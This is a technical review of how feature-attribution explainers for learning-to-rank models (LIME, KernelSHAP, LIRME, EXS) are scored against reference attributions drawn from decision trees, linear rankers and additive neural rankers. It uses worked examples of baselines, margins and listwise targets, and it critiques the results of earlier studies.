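# Reference attributions read from inside neural ranking models, and their use in scoring explanations

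## Why explanations of ranking models need a reference to be scored against

A ranking model scores each document for a query, and sorting the documents by score produces the results a person sees after searching the web, a shop or a music catalogue. Many ranking models are now neural networks, and nobody can tell by looking at such a network why it ranked one document above another. Explainers are methods for answering that question. They take one output of a model and produce a feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number for how much it contributed to that output.

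Explainers often give different attributions for the same output, and there is usually no known right answer to check them against. To score explainers, researchers use a reference attribution, which they treat as the right answer. One proposal is to derive this reference from the network's own weights, activations or gradients. The proposal began as a suggestion at the end of a 2022 study of tree models, where its logic is easiest to see.

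### Ranking models and how researchers grade them

Agarwal (2024), in *Unified Framework for Pointwise Explainable Information Retrieval*, describes the typical modern ranking system as having two stages. First, a fast formula, usually BM25, picks a short list of candidates from the whole collection. BM25 scores a document by how often the query's words occur in it, how rare those words are and how long the document is. A slower neural model then re-scores only the candidates. The neural re-scoring is the stage that needs explanation, since people can already follow the formula.

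Deep rankers come in two main kinds. The first takes a fixed vector of numbers for each pair of query and document, such as the BM25 scores of the title and body and the number of links to the page. These rankers are feed-forward networks, layers of weighted sums with a simple non-linear function between them, ending in one number. The second kind is the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, which computes a score from the text of the query and document. *Rank-LIME* (Chowdhury, Rahimi and Allan, 2023) explains transformer rankers built on the language models BERT and T5. A feature is a named column in a table for a feature-vector network but usually a word for a transformer, and one document may have hundreds of words.

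To grade a ranking model, researchers need people's judgements of how relevant each document is, say from 0 to 2. NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain) then measures how close the model's order is to the best possible order. In its common form, a document with grade $g$ at position $i$ gets $(2^g-1)/\log_2(i+1)$ points, so a relevant document gets fewer points the lower it is ranked. NDCG is the total divided by the total for the ideal order, and its maximum is 1. If a model ranks three documents with grades 2, 0 and 1 in that order, they get 3 + 0 + 0.5 = 3.5 points. The ideal order would get 3.63, so the NDCG is 0.96. The reverse of the ideal order (0, 1, 2) still gets 2.13 points, an NDCG of 0.59, because very low values are hard to reach on a short list.

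In Agarwal's definitions, a pointwise explanation accounts for the score or position of a single document, a pairwise explanation for why one document ranked above another, and a listwise explanation for the entire order. (The same terms also name ways of training a ranker.) Pointwise explanations are the most common, but together they do not explain the ranking. Chowdhury and colleagues found in early experiments that the features picked out one document at a time could not reliably rebuild the original order. This is because a query word that occurs equally often in all ten candidates may supply most of every score and still have no effect on which document comes first. *Valid Explanations for Learning to Rank Models* (2020) also requires an explanation of a ranking to describe the differences in rank between items as well as the relevance of each.

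Rank-LIME tries to explain a whole ranked list with one set of feature weights. Chowdhury and colleagues used those weights to rebuild the BERT ranker's order on 50 queries from MS MARCO, a large collection of web-search questions. The rebuilt order had a Kendall's tau of 0.47 with the ranker's own (tau measures agreement between two orders, and 1 means they are identical). The best combination of explanations made for pairs of documents got 0.42, and random weights got 0.19. Rank-LIME's order was the closest of these, but it was still some way from the ranker's.

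### How LIME, KernelSHAP, LIRME and EXS produce attributions

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) treats the model as a black box: it needs the outputs and nothing else. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) sets out the recipe. LIME generates a large number of random variants of the input in question and runs the model on all of them, which yields an artificial dataset of inputs and outputs. It then fits a simple surrogate model to that dataset, normally a linear one with few non-zero coefficients. The coefficients are the attribution, though some users multiply each by the feature's value. Variants close to the original count for more in the fit. With $d$ for the document, $d'_j$ for its variants, $f$ for the ranker and $g$ for the surrogate, LIME looks for the $g$ that minimises

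$$\sum_j k(d'_j,d)\,\bigl(g(d'_j)-f(d'_j)\bigr)^2 + \text{penalty}, \qquad k(d'_j,d)=\exp\bigl(-\mathrm{dist}(d'_j,d)^2/h\bigr),$$

where the penalty keeps the coefficients small or few and $h$ sets how quickly the weight falls off with distance. The user has to choose $h$, the number of variants and the way of making them, and each choice can change the answer.

KernelSHAP keeps this scheme but weights the variants so that the coefficients come out as Shapley values. The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way of dividing a joint payoff among players. Here the features are the players. Let $v(S)$ be the model's average output when the features in the set $S$ keep the document's values and all the others take values from a baseline, the input or distribution of inputs that serves as the point of comparison. The Shapley value of feature $j$, out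 of $M$ features in the set $N$, is

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr).$$

The Shapley value of feature $j$ is the average change in the output when $j$ is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features one at a time. For example, suppose a model has two features, A and B, and its output is 0.2 with neither, 0.5 with A alone, 0.3 with B alone and 0.9 with both. A adds 0.3 if it joins first and 0.6 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 0.45. B adds 0.1 or 0.4, so its value is 0.25. The two values sum to 0.7, which is the difference between the full output and the baseline output, and this equality holds for any number of features.

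With 46 features there are about 70 trillion subsets, too many to run the model on. KernelSHAP samples some of them and fits a linear model in which a subset of size $|S|$ has the weight $(M-1)/\bigl(\binom{M}{|S|}|S|(M-|S|)\bigr)$, which is largest for subsets that are nearly empty or nearly full. The fit would return the exact Shapley values if it used every subset, but with a sample it returns estimates.

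Neither method is specific to ranking. To apply them to a ranker, one treats its score as an ordinary numerical prediction. Rahnama, Galera Alfaro and colleagues did this in *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Neural Ranking Models* for a neural ranker whose score is a sum of one-feature networks. LIRME and EXS are versions of LIME made for rankers, originally for text.

*LIRME* (Verma and Ganguly, 2019) made the smaller change. According to Agarwal, the method perturbs the document's text, records the ranker's scores for the perturbed copies and fits a ridge regression (a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients) that predicts those scores from the words each copy contains. Each word's coefficient is its attribution.

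Singh and Anand (2018), in *EXS*, wanted to keep LIME in its original form, as an explainer of classifiers, and so they needed to turn a score into a probability that the document is relevant. They offer three ways. The top-k binary label is 1 if the perturbed copy scores higher than the document in $k$-th place, and 0 otherwise. The rank-based label is $1-\text{rank}/k$ for a copy that would make the top $k$, and 0 for any other. The score-based label compares the copy $d'$ with the top document $d_1$:

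$$1-\frac{R(q,d_1)-R(q,d')}{R(q,d_1)},$$

where $R(q,d)$ is the ranker's score for document $d$ and query $q$. If the top document scores 8 and the copy 6, the label is 0.75. Singh and Anand then train a linear support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, on 2,000 perturbed copies and read the attribution from its coefficients. By setting $k$ to the rank of a rival document, they also get an answer to why one result beat another.

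EXS explains how a document ranks relative to the rest of the list, while LIRME explains its raw score. Their attributions can therefore differ without either being wrong, which makes it harder to say which explainer is better.

### A black box supplies no correct attribution

For a few models, the correct explanation is known. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) shows that for a linear model over TF-IDF values, which are word counts adjusted for how common each word is, LIME returns each word's coefficient multiplied by its TF-IDF value, up to a constant and small errors. This is what one would hope for, and one can confirm it because the coefficients are visible. A deep ranker has no per-feature coefficients to compare an explanation with.

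This matters more because explainers disagree. *A study on the Interpretability of Neural Retrieval Models using DeepSHAP* (2019) tested DeepSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by passing contributions backwards through the network's layers, and raised concerns about the robustness and accuracy of explanations of neural rankers. Chowdhury and colleagues report that the DeepSHAP explanations in that study diverged significantly from those of LIME. Such divergence suggests a problem but doesn't show which attribution to reject.

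Researchers have tried substitutes for the missing reference. Verma and Ganguly scored LIRME on consistency (the explanation should change little when the number of samples or the explanation's length changes) and correctness (the words it picks should be frequent in relevant documents). LIRME scored at most 30% on correctness. In *Evaluating Local Model-Agnostic Explanations of Learning to Rank Models with Decision Paths*, Rahnama and Bütepage (2022) accept the idea of consistency but call this definition of correctness unjustifiable. They argue that nobody knows whether a given ranker has learned to use raw word frequencies, and that rankers over feature vectors seldom receive them, since their inputs are usually processed quantities such as BM25. Their objection seems right, because such a measure rewards agreement with a person's idea of relevance, and the ranker may have learned something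 else. Consistency is also insufficient, since an explainer that returned the same wrong list every time would score perfectly.

Other substitutes involve changing the features that an explanation ranks highest or lowest and recording how the score changes. In *Local Point-Wise Explanations of LambdaMART*, Rahnama, Bütepage and Boström later tested eight attributions, one of them random, with several such measures on three public ranking datasets. No explainer came first on all of them. On one dataset, KernelSHAP came first on one measure, a simple feature-replacement method on another and a version of EXS on a third.

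They also define fidelity as a squared error between the ranker's score and the sum of feature values multiplied by attributions, yet they count large values as good. By that reading, the random attribution came out best on two of the three datasets. A large squared error should count against an explanation, so they probably misread a poor result as a good one. Mistakes like this are easy to make with indirect measures. Comparing explanations directly with a right answer would be simpler, if one were available.

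### Decision paths as the reference

Rahnama and Bütepage got around the problem by choosing models whose internals contain an answer that people can read, such as decision trees. Each internal node of a decision tree compares one feature with a threshold and sends the document left or right, and the leaf it reaches holds the predicted score. Every node also has a mean, the average relevance grade of the training documents that reached it.

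Suppose the root of a tree has a mean of 0.40 and tests the BM25 score of the title. A particular document goes from there to a node with a mean of 0.60, which tests the length of the page, and then to a node with a mean of 0.55, which tests the BM25 score of the body. It ends at a leaf with a mean of 0.70, which is the prediction. Each feature's contribution is the change in the mean from the node that tests it to the next node: +0.20 for the title, −0.05 for the length and +0.15 for the body. Added to the root's 0.40, these contributions give 0.70. If the path tests a feature twice, its contribution is the sum of the two changes. A feature that the path never tests gets zero.

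Rahnama and Bütepage took this method from earlier work by Saabas on random forests and called the result the impurity-based ground truth. The name is a little misleading, since impurity normally refers to the spread of grades within a node, while the quantities that sum to the prediction are means. They added a second reference attribution, the feature frequency, which is the share of the path's tests that use each feature. In the small tree, each of the three features gets one third. Frequency has no sign and does not measure the size of an effect, and its values do not sum to the score. For a model made of several trees, Rahnama and Bütepage average either quantity over the trees.

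They defend both on the grounds that only the decision path determines a tree's score. This is true in one sense, because changing only a feature that the path never tests cannot move the document to another leaf. But KernelSHAP and LIME change several features at once, which sends variants down other branches, where the tree may test that feature. KernelSHAP can therefore give the feature a non-zero value without any estimation error, because it measures something different from the reference.

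The method also favours features that the tree tests late, a bias that Rahnama and Bütepage acknowledge. For example, a model might output 1 when two yes-or-no features are both "yes" and 0 otherwise, with all four combinations equally common. The mean output is 0.25 at the root, 0.5 after the first "yes" and 1 after the second. The feature that the tree tests first therefore gets 0.25 and the other gets 0.5, although the model treats them identically. The Shapley value gives each 0.375. So even in a tree, where we can inspect every number, those numbers alone do not determine the right attribution.

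### What the 2022 study found

Rahnama and Bütepage trained a single decision tree of depth 4 and a LambdaMART model with three trees on MQ2008, a public dataset that describes each query-document pair with several dozen numerical features. LambdaMART builds its trees in sequence, each correcting the ones before it, and trains on pairs of documents to learn which should rank higher. The researchers then ran LIRME and EXS, with 2,000 samples each, on all 1,963 documents of the 156 test queries, and compared every explanation with the two reference attributions.

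Both explainers needed changes to work on numbers instead of words. For LIRME, the authors cut each feature's range into quarters and recorded only whether a variant stayed in the document's own quarter. For EXS, they replaced randomly chosen features with their average values. They measured agreement in three ways: an AUC for picking out the five most important features (0.5 is chance), Spearman's correlation between the two orders of features (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) and a similarity computed from Euclidean distance. These are the averages Rahnama and Bütepage report:

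| Model | Measure | LIRME, impurity | EXS, impurity | LIRME, frequency | EXS, frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | AUC | 0.652 | 0.697 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Decision tree | Spearman | 0.293 | 0.303 | 0.291 | 0.30 |
| Decision tree | Euclidean | 0.825 | 0.848 | 0.61 | 0.626 |
| LambdaMART | AUC | 0.567 | 0.576 | 0.582 | 0.595 |
| LambdaMART | Spearman | 0.122 | 0.12 | 0.142 | 0.135 |
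| LambdaMART | Euclidean | 0.819 | 0.743 | 0.75 | 0.73 |

For the single tree, EXS is slightly ahead of LIRME throughout. The authors had expected LIRME to do better against the impurity reference, because LIRME explains the raw score and the values in that reference sum to the raw score.

For LambdaMART, they write that LIRME beats EXS on every measure and conclude that the best explainer depends on the model, but their table does not support this. EXS has the higher AUC against both references. LIRME leads on Spearman's correlation by 0.002 and 0.007, while the scores of individual documents have a standard deviation of about 0.15. LIRME has a sizeable lead only on the Euclidean measure against the impurity reference.

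Another reason to doubt the EXS figures is that Rahnama and Bütepage print the score-based label without the leading "1 −". In the earlier example, a copy scoring 6 against a top score of 8 would then get a label of 0.25 instead of the 0.75 that Singh and Anand give it. A label that falls as the score rises reverses the sign of every attribution. This does not affect the AUC, which uses absolute values, but it could invalidate a comparison of signed values. The positive correlations for EXS suggest that either the error is only in the printed formula or the comparison used absolute values throughout.

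Overall agreement is low, and the authors describe the Spearman correlations as negligible. This is partly due to the reference attribution. A tree of depth 4 tests at most four features on any path, so all the other features are tied at zero. An explanation that ordered those four perfectly but gave small unequal weights to the rest would reach a correlation of only about 0.5. Compared with that, a correlation of 0.30 is mediocre rather than negligible.

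The LambdaMART half of the study has a more serious weakness. The model's average NDCG was 0.066 on test queries with about thirteen documents each. A list of thirteen with its single relevant document in last place would score 0.26. An average of 0.066 is possible only if the authors counted just the first few positions, or counted queries without any relevant document as zero, and they mention neither. The model probably ranks poorly however the score was calculated.

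An explanation can be faithful to a bad ranker, since faithfulness depends only on what the model computes. The LambdaMART rows are therefore a legitimate test of LIRME and EXS on that particular model, but they are poor evidence about LambdaMART as search engines use it. They also give little support to the authors' suggestion that explanations get less accurate as models get more complex, because the two models differ in much more than complexity. The selected settings required each leaf to hold at least 0.15, apparently as a share of the training documents. If so, each tree could have at most six leaves, and the whole model could make at most fifteen splits. Such a model gives many different documents the same score, and a surrogate learns little from document variants that leave the score unchanged.

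The same group's later study of LambdaMART supports the same conclusion. Rahnama and colleagues trained a different LambdaMART on MQ2008, with the default settings of a widely used software library, and again compared explanations with the split frequencies on the decision paths. Kendall's tau was 0.46 for LIRME, 0.45 for score-based EXS and 0.57 for KernelSHAP, with random attributions at about zero. They cite an NDCG of 0.79 over the top ten results for those settings, but they took it from an earlier paper and did not measure it on their own model. They also changed how EXS generates its variants, so the two studies are not directly comparable. Still, the figures are several times those of 2022, on a stricter measure of agreement, and the simplest explanation is that the 2022 model was unusual. KernelSHAP, a general-purpose explainer, also did better than LIRME and EXS, which were designed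 for ranking.

Later researchers adopted the 2022 study's procedure of picking a model, extracting an attribution from its internals, and scoring explainers by their similarity to that attribution. Rahnama and Bütepage regard the restriction to trees as the main limitation of their method. Neural networks have no decision path, so the method cannot score explanations of them, and by then they held the best results in ranking tasks such as image search and question answering. Rahnama and Bütepage therefore propose, as future work, extracting ground truth scores from the internal structures of neural networks, but they do not say which structures.

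## Deciding what the reference should measure

As with decision trees, the numbers inside even a simple linear ranker do not determine the right attribution. Before extracting a reference attribution, researchers have to choose whether to explain one document's score, the margin between two scores, or the whole order. They also have to choose whether to measure sensitivity or contribution, and contributions need a baseline.

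### One linear ranker, four correct attributions

Suppose a ranker computes $F(x)=2x_1+x_2+0.5x_3$. Features 1 and 2 describe how well the document matches the query. Feature 3 is the number of words in the query, so it has the same value for every candidate. Document A is (0.2, 0.8, 3.0), document B is (0.6, 0.3, 3.0), and the mean over the collection for this query is (0.3, 0.2, 3.0). A scores 2.7 and B scores 3.0, so B ranks higher. The mean document would score 2.3.

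| Quantity | Formula | Question | Values for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | $\partial F/\partial x_f = w_f$ | Which feature would move A's score fastest? | (2, 1, 0.5) |
| Contribution from zero | $w_f a_f$ | What is A's score made of? | (0.4, 0.8, 1.5) |
| Contribution from the mean | $w_f(a_f-\mu_f)$ | Why does A score more than an average document? | (−0.2, 0.6, 0) |
| Share of the margin over B | $w_f(a_f-b_f)$ | Why does A rank below B? | (−0.8, 0.5, 0) |

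The gradient ranks feature 1 first, the contributions from zero rank feature 3 first, and the contributions from the mean rank feature 2 first. Feature 1 also ranks first in the margin, but there it counts against A. All four are correct readings of the same weights, so an explainer that recovered one perfectly would still look wrong if researchers scored it against another.

### Sensitivity and contribution

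Sensitivity needs no baseline, but it depends on the units. If a developer stored feature 1 as a percentage, its weight would fall from 2 to 0.02 and the feature would drop from first place to last, even though every score would stay the same. Its contribution measured from a baseline of zero would still be 0.4. Sensitivity also doesn't reflect how much a feature varies in practice. It suits questions about small edits, such as which change to a page would raise its score most.

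Contributions divide up the difference between the score and the score at a baseline $b$, so they sum to $F(x)-F(b)$. In a network with a non-linear score, the slope changes on the way from $b$ to $x$. One solution, integrated gradients, is to follow a straight line and average the slope along it:

$$c_f=(x_f-b_f)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_f}\bigl(b+t(x-b)\bigr)\,dt.$$

For a linear ranker this gives $w_f(x_f-b_f)$, as in the table. For other models, the contributions depend on the route from the baseline to the document. *A Mathematical Theory of Ranking* (Cheng, 2026) shows this with the score $F=x_1x_2$, where the baseline (1, 2) scores 2 and the document (4, 1) scores 4. Changing feature 1 first gives contributions of 6 for feature 1 and −4 for feature 2. Changing feature 2 first gives 3 and −1, and moving along the straight line gives 4.5 and −2.5. Each pair sums to 2, the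 difference between the two scores.

Cheng proves that, for smooth scores, every route gives the same contributions only if the model is additive. When features interact, the contribution of feature 1 is undefined until someone chooses a route or a rule for averaging over routes, such as the Shapley value. Anyone who publishes a reference attribution for a deep ranker should therefore state which one they used.

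### Choosing the baseline

A zero baseline is often not neutral. No candidate for a three-word query can have a zero in feature 3, so that feature's contribution of 1.5 comes from comparing A with a document that cannot exist. Using the mean over the query's own documents removes the problem, but a mean over all training queries can bring it back. If feature 3 averaged 1.0 across the training queries and the other means stayed the same, A's contributions would be (−0.2, 0.6, 1.0), and feature 3's would again be the largest. The training-set mean is a reasonable baseline to explain why all the scores for one query are high, but not to explain the order of its results.

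The baseline also determines whether a feature's contribution is positive or negative. *ShaRP* (Pliatsika, Fonseca and colleagues, 2025) explains a ranking of 189 American computer science departments based on their publications. A few very high scores pull up the average, and over 70% of the departments fall below it. So many departments, including some that rank fairly well, get negative contributions for most or all of their features.

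A single average document and a sample of real documents also give different baselines. With $F=x_1x_2$, the documents (0, 2) and (2, 0) both score 0, but their mean, (1, 1), scores 1. The two baselines agree only for linear models.

These choices have large effects on real rankers. Chowdhury, Zick and Allan (2025) note in *RankSHAP* that the 2019 study of DeepSHAP found little correlation between attributions for the same query when the baseline changed. Pliatsika and colleagues consider a neutral baseline hard to find in most settings. To compare two items, however, they use one as the baseline for the other, so they don't need a neutral one.

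### Changes to the scores that leave the order alone

Suppose a ranker adds some function of the query, $h(q)$, to every document's score. The order does not change, because $h(q)$ cancels in every margin:

$$\bigl(F(q,x_i)+h(q)\bigr)-\bigl(F(q,x_j)+h(q)\bigr)=F(q,x_i)-F(q,x_j).$$

Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Learning-to-Rank with Generalized Additive Models*, point out that most training losses for ranking also use only differences between scores. Such a loss does nothing to fix the size of $h(q)$, and two training runs could end with very different values. (Additive models have a related freedom, since constants can move from one sub-score to another without changing the total.)

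In the linear example, raising the weight of feature 3 from 0.5 to 5 would not change the ranking for any query. A's gradient would become (2, 1, 5), and its contributions from zero would become (0.4, 0.8, 15). A reference built on either would show feature 3 as by far the most important, although it cannot affect the order of the documents.

Increasing transformations of the score cause a subtler problem, because they can change whether it is additive. Cheng notes that they preserve every pairwise comparison and therefore the order. Taking the exponential of the linear score gives A about 14.9 and B about 20.1, so B still ranks above A, but the transformed score is no longer additive. Starting from the mean document, switching to A's value of feature 2 adds 8.2 if it comes first and 6.7 if feature 1 has already changed. On the original scale it adds 0.6 either way. A transformation can also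 make a score additive, as the logarithm does to $x_1x_2$ when the features are positive, so explaining the logarithm removes the ambiguity in Cheng's example.

Such transformations affect gradients less. An increasing transformation multiplies all the slopes for one document by the same number, so the features keep their order within that document, but comparisons of slopes between documents are not preserved.

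Score references can also mislead about ranking order even when no feature is constant. *Faithfully Explaining Rankings in a News Recommender System* (ter Hoeve, Schuth et al., 2018) gives the example of a linear ranker with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, whose third feature can only vary between 0.6 and 1. That feature contributes most to the top document's score. Lowering it to 0.6 leaves the document in first place with 0.8 points, but lowering the second feature to 0 leaves it with 0.7 points, below the runner-up.

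In *RankingSHAP*, Heuss, de Rijke and Anand (2024) built a model for ranking job candidates and gave it a list on which everyone met the job requirements. The SHAP values for the individual scores still included a contribution from meeting them. In the ranking of computer science departments, Pliatsika and colleagues found that interdisciplinary work contributed most to the score of Texas A&M, which placed 34th, but systems research contributed most to its rank.

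### The margin between two documents

The margin $F(x_i)-F(x_j)$ is the simplest target that reflects ranking order, since its sign decides which document ranks higher. Terms that depend only on the query cancel. Cheng recommends attributing the margin directly, with one document as the baseline for the other, instead of explaining each score separately and subtracting the attributions.

For a linear ranker the two approaches agree if both scores use the same baseline. B's contributions from the mean are (0.6, 0.1, 0), and subtracting them from A's gives (−0.8, 0.5, 0) again. With the score $x_1x_2$, the two approaches can disagree about the sign of a feature's attribution. Integrated gradients from zero give each feature half of the score, so document (4, 1) gets (2, 2) and document (1, 2) gets (1, 1). The difference is (1, 1), which suggests that feature 2 helps the first document rank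 higher. But the first document has less of feature 2, and more of it would raise either score, so the attribution to feature 2 should be negative, as it is in the direct attribution, (4.5, −2.5).

A zero in the margin means that the two documents did not differ on that feature, but the ranker may still have used it. Zhuang and colleagues describe rankers in which query features set the weights of document features, so that distance can count for more in a search for hotels than in one for a convention centre. Because both documents share the query, a direct attribution of the margin gives query features zero, even if a different query would have reversed the order. Measuring their influence requires a baseline taken from other queries and applied to both documents at once. Changing feature 3 in A alone moves the margin by 0.5 per unit, but that change could never occur in a real search,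 where both documents have the same query features.

*Towards Axiomatic Explanations for Neural Ranking Models* (2021) uses general rules about good rankings to explain the order of pairs of documents. On two collections, Robust04 and MS MARCO, it reports poor fidelity for pairs with small score differences and better fidelity for pairs with large ones. Score differences were also slightly more useful than rank differences for building the explanations. The poor fidelity on close pairs makes sense because their terms nearly cancel. In the linear example, an explainer that overestimated feature 2's share of the margin by 0.31 would predict the wrong winner. Studies that use margins should therefore report results separately for close and distant pairs.

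### When the whole order is worth explaining

ter Hoeve and colleagues argue that only listwise explanations can be faithful to a ranking. Their example does not prove this, as the change in order is a swap between the top document and the runner-up, which a pairwise comparison would also reveal. They add that many rankers train on whole lists. But a model that scores each document separately and sorts the results still works through margins, however its developers trained it.

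A better argument comes from an example in Pliatsika and colleagues' work, in which college applicants are scored by 0.4 × GPA + 0.4 × SAT + 0.2 × essay. The GPA and SAT marks of each of the top six add up to 9, so the essay alone determines their order, even though it has the lowest weight. The margin between two of them, Bob (4, 5, 5) and Dia (5, 4, 4), splits into −0.4 for GPA, 0.4 for SAT and 0.2 for the essay. The essay's share is the smallest, but it equals the whole margin because the GPA and SAT terms cancel.

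A listwise target can recover the essay's role. Let $\pi$ be the original order and $\pi_S$ the order after every feature outside the set $S$ has taken one common value for all documents. The payoff for the Shapley formula is then

$$v(S)=\tau(\pi,\pi_S),$$

where $\tau$ is Kendall's tau. Thirteen of the fifteen pairs among the six applicants have different scores. If $\tau$ is the number of those pairs that keep their order minus the number that reverse, divided by thirteen, the Shapley values are 0.87 for the essay, 0.41 for SAT and −0.28 for GPA.

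This target has other advantages. Applying an increasing transformation to the scores doesn't change it. It also gives zero credit to a query feature that only shifts the scores, but can give credit to one that changes the weights of other features.

The main disadvantage is the amount of computation. Each subset of features now requires re-scoring and re-sorting all the candidates, so with many features the reference can only be an estimate with sampling error. Researchers also have to choose a measure of agreement (RankingSHAP uses Kendall's tau and RankSHAP uses NDCG), and the choice can change which features appear most important. The calculation also treats the network as a black box, whereas an internal reference is meant to be read from inside it.

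Averaging over margins is easier because it only needs attributions of margins, which the network's internals can supply. For each pair, Cheng divides the absolute size of each feature's term by the sum of the absolute sizes, then averages these shares over pairs. For the thirteen pairs of applicants, the essay gets 56% and GPA and SAT get 22% each. This method loses the signs of the terms, but it also puts the essay first.

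The full listwise calculation seems worth the computation when an explainer returns one attribution for a whole query, or when strong features offset each other, as GPA and SAT do here. For an explainer of single documents or pairs, it would take a lot of computation and measure the wrong quantity.

Rank itself might seem the obvious target, but gradients of it are useless. For document $i$,

$$\text{rank}_i=1+\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbf{1}[s_j>s_i],$$

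where $s_i$ is its score and each term is 1 if document $j$ scores higher and 0 otherwise. If A and B are the only candidates, raising A's feature 1 by 0.1 gives A a score of 2.9 and leaves it second. Just past 0.15 it jumps to first. The slope is zero everywhere except at the tie, where it does not exist. Kendall's tau and NDCG have the same steps.

Researchers can replace the steps in rank with smooth curves, and Rank-LIME (Chowdhury et al.) uses differentiable ranking losses to fit its surrogate. But smoothing does not make the gradient of a document's rank more informative. If the ranker scores documents separately, the slope of the smoothed rank with respect to each of a document's own features is the slope of its score multiplied by a factor shared by all the features. The features keep the same order, so a reference for rank has to use contributions.

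### Matching the reference to the explainer

The following procedure applies these distinctions to an explainer under test.

1. Find the exact number that the explainer approximates, such as a raw score, a probability or a measure of agreement between orders. Build the reference for that number on the same scale.
2. Check whether the attributions are sensitivities or contributions. A surrogate fitted to feature values estimates slopes. A surrogate fitted to yes-or-no variables for whether each feature kept its value estimates contributions.
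3. Use the explainer's baseline, including whether it comes from the same query.
4. For a question about order, change query features in all the documents together.
5. Make signs and sizes comparable. A better rank is a lower number, for example, and the pairwise contributions that Pliatsika and colleagues report add up to half the difference in rank.
6. Run the explainer on a linear ranker first. If it disagrees with the reference there, where the answer is known for every target, the two probably measure different things.

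For the explainers described so far, the procedure gives these matches:

| Explainer | What it approximates | Suitable reference |
|---|---|---|
| LIME or LIRME, fitted to feature values | Slope of the score near the document | Gradient, averaged over the same neighbourhood |
| LIME or LIRME, fitted to yes-or-no variables | Change in score when features lose their values | Contributions from the replacement values |
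| KernelSHAP | Score minus the average score over a sample | Shapley contributions from the same sample |
| EXS, score-based label | Score divided by the top document's score | Contributions to the score |
| EXS, top-k label set at a rival's rank | Whether the document still beats the rival | Contributions to the sign of the margin |
| Rank-LIME | Order of the list | Listwise contributions |

A method's name is a poor guide to what it measures, as the two versions of EXS show. The score-based label simplifies to $R(q,d')/R(q,d_1)$, the raw score divided by a constant, so it belongs with the score references even though Singh and Anand designed it for rankings. It also depends on the arbitrary level of the scores. For example, adding 10 to scores of 8 and 6 changes the score-based label from 0.75 to 0.89 but leaves the top-k label unchanged, because the top-k label uses only the order of the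 documents.

Even for the top-k label, the margin split of (−0.8, 0.5, 0) is the right comparison only if EXS replaces features with the rival's values. If it uses average values instead and keeps the rival fixed, it measures how A's difference from an average document affects its chances against B. For a linear ranker, the contributions to that margin are (−0.2, 0.6, 0), so feature 2 has the largest contribution in magnitude instead of feature 1.

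## Neural rankers built as sums of one-feature networks

In an additive model, each feature's contribution is the same along every path from the baseline to the document, so researchers only have to choose the baseline. This makes additive rankers the easiest neural networks to take a reference attribution from. In 2024 Rahnama and colleagues did this and found that KernelSHAP agreed with the reference about as well as random numbers did, even though it should be exact on an additive model. Earlier tests on simpler additive models suggest possible reasons.

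### Linear models and classifiers

A linear regression computes $w_0+\sum_j w_jx_j$, and the term $w_jx_j$ is an obvious candidate for feature $j$'s share of the output. A classifier outputs a probability, which is not a sum of such terms, but the logarithm of the odds sometimes is. Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*, worked this out for two classifiers. For logistic regression,

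$$\log\frac{P(c\mid x)}{P(\neg c\mid x)}=w_0+\sum_j w_jx_j,$$

so the terms are the same as in linear regression. Gaussian naive Bayes fits a normal distribution to each feature in each class and treats the features as independent. There, feature $j$'s term is the logarithm of how much likelier its value is in class $c$ than outside it. The researchers later named these terms model-intrinsic additive scores. As Rahnama notes in a summary of the work, the comparison is only fair if the explainers also explain the log odds and not the probability.

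One of their examples is a logistic regression with two yes-or-no features, each with a weight of 0.422. For the input (1, 0), the scores $w_jx_j$ are 0.422 and 0. Feature 2 scores zero because $w_jx_j$ measures a feature's contribution relative to a baseline of zero. If each feature is 1 half of the time and the baseline is the average input, the presence of feature 1 raises the log odds by 0.211 and the absence of feature 2 lowers them by 0.211.

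Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues compared their scores with LIME, KernelSHAP and local permutation importance (LPI), which replaces one feature's value with each of the values it takes in the dataset and averages the change in the output. They measured agreement by Spearman's correlation between absolute values and counted an explainer as faithful if its average correlation was above 0.7. The first version of the study used 20 datasets and the final version used 40. LIME and KernelSHAP were faithful for linear regression on most datasets, but often not for the classifiers. On one dataset, the best explainer averaged 0.075 for logistic regression and 0.061 for naive Bayes.

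Rahnama calls the failures surprising, and for logistic regression they are, because its log odds are exactly as linear as the output of a linear regression. The baseline may be to blame. Take any additive model $F(x)=\sum_j f_j(x_j)$, and let KernelSHAP fill in missing features from a background dataset, without regard to the values it keeps. Adding feature $j$ then changes the average output by the same amount whichever features are already there. The Shapley value is an average of equal numbers:

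$$\phi_j=f_j(x_j)-\mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)],$$

where the expectation is the mean over the background. LPI computes the same quantity with the opposite sign, and the study ignored signs. So KernelSHAP and LPI had the same target, and for a linear function it differs from $w_jx_j$ by $w_j$ times the feature's mean.

The researchers standardised the numerical features, which removed the difference between their means and zero. Categorical features, however, became columns of zeros and ones, whose means are above zero. For both classifiers, agreement fell as the number of categorical features rose. KernelSHAP also lost its lead on logistic regression when the researchers rescaled the features to between 0 and 1, which again moves the means away from zero. One would expect these patterns if the reference and the explainers used different baselines.

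LPI and KernelSHAP were estimating the same numbers, so where LPI beat KernelSHAP, the gap must come from estimation, for example from different background data or from features that KernelSHAP dropped. This weakens Rahnama's inference that additive explanations have no necessary advantage on additive models, which is based on LPI beating LIME and KernelSHAP on many datasets.

### Tests that correct for the baseline

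Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, took more care over what each explainer measures. Their models are sums of terms that each use one or more features. They converted the explanations to the scale of those terms before comparing them. For LIME, they undid the scaling of the inputs and multiplied each coefficient by the feature's value. For KernelSHAP, they added the mean of the true term to each value.

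An explainer gives each feature its own number, so its attributions can't be compared directly with a term that uses several features. The MatchEffects algorithm groups features that share a term, directly or through other features, and compares the group's total attribution with the total of its terms. Grouping introduces no error for exact Shapley values, because the values within a group always sum to the group's output minus its average.

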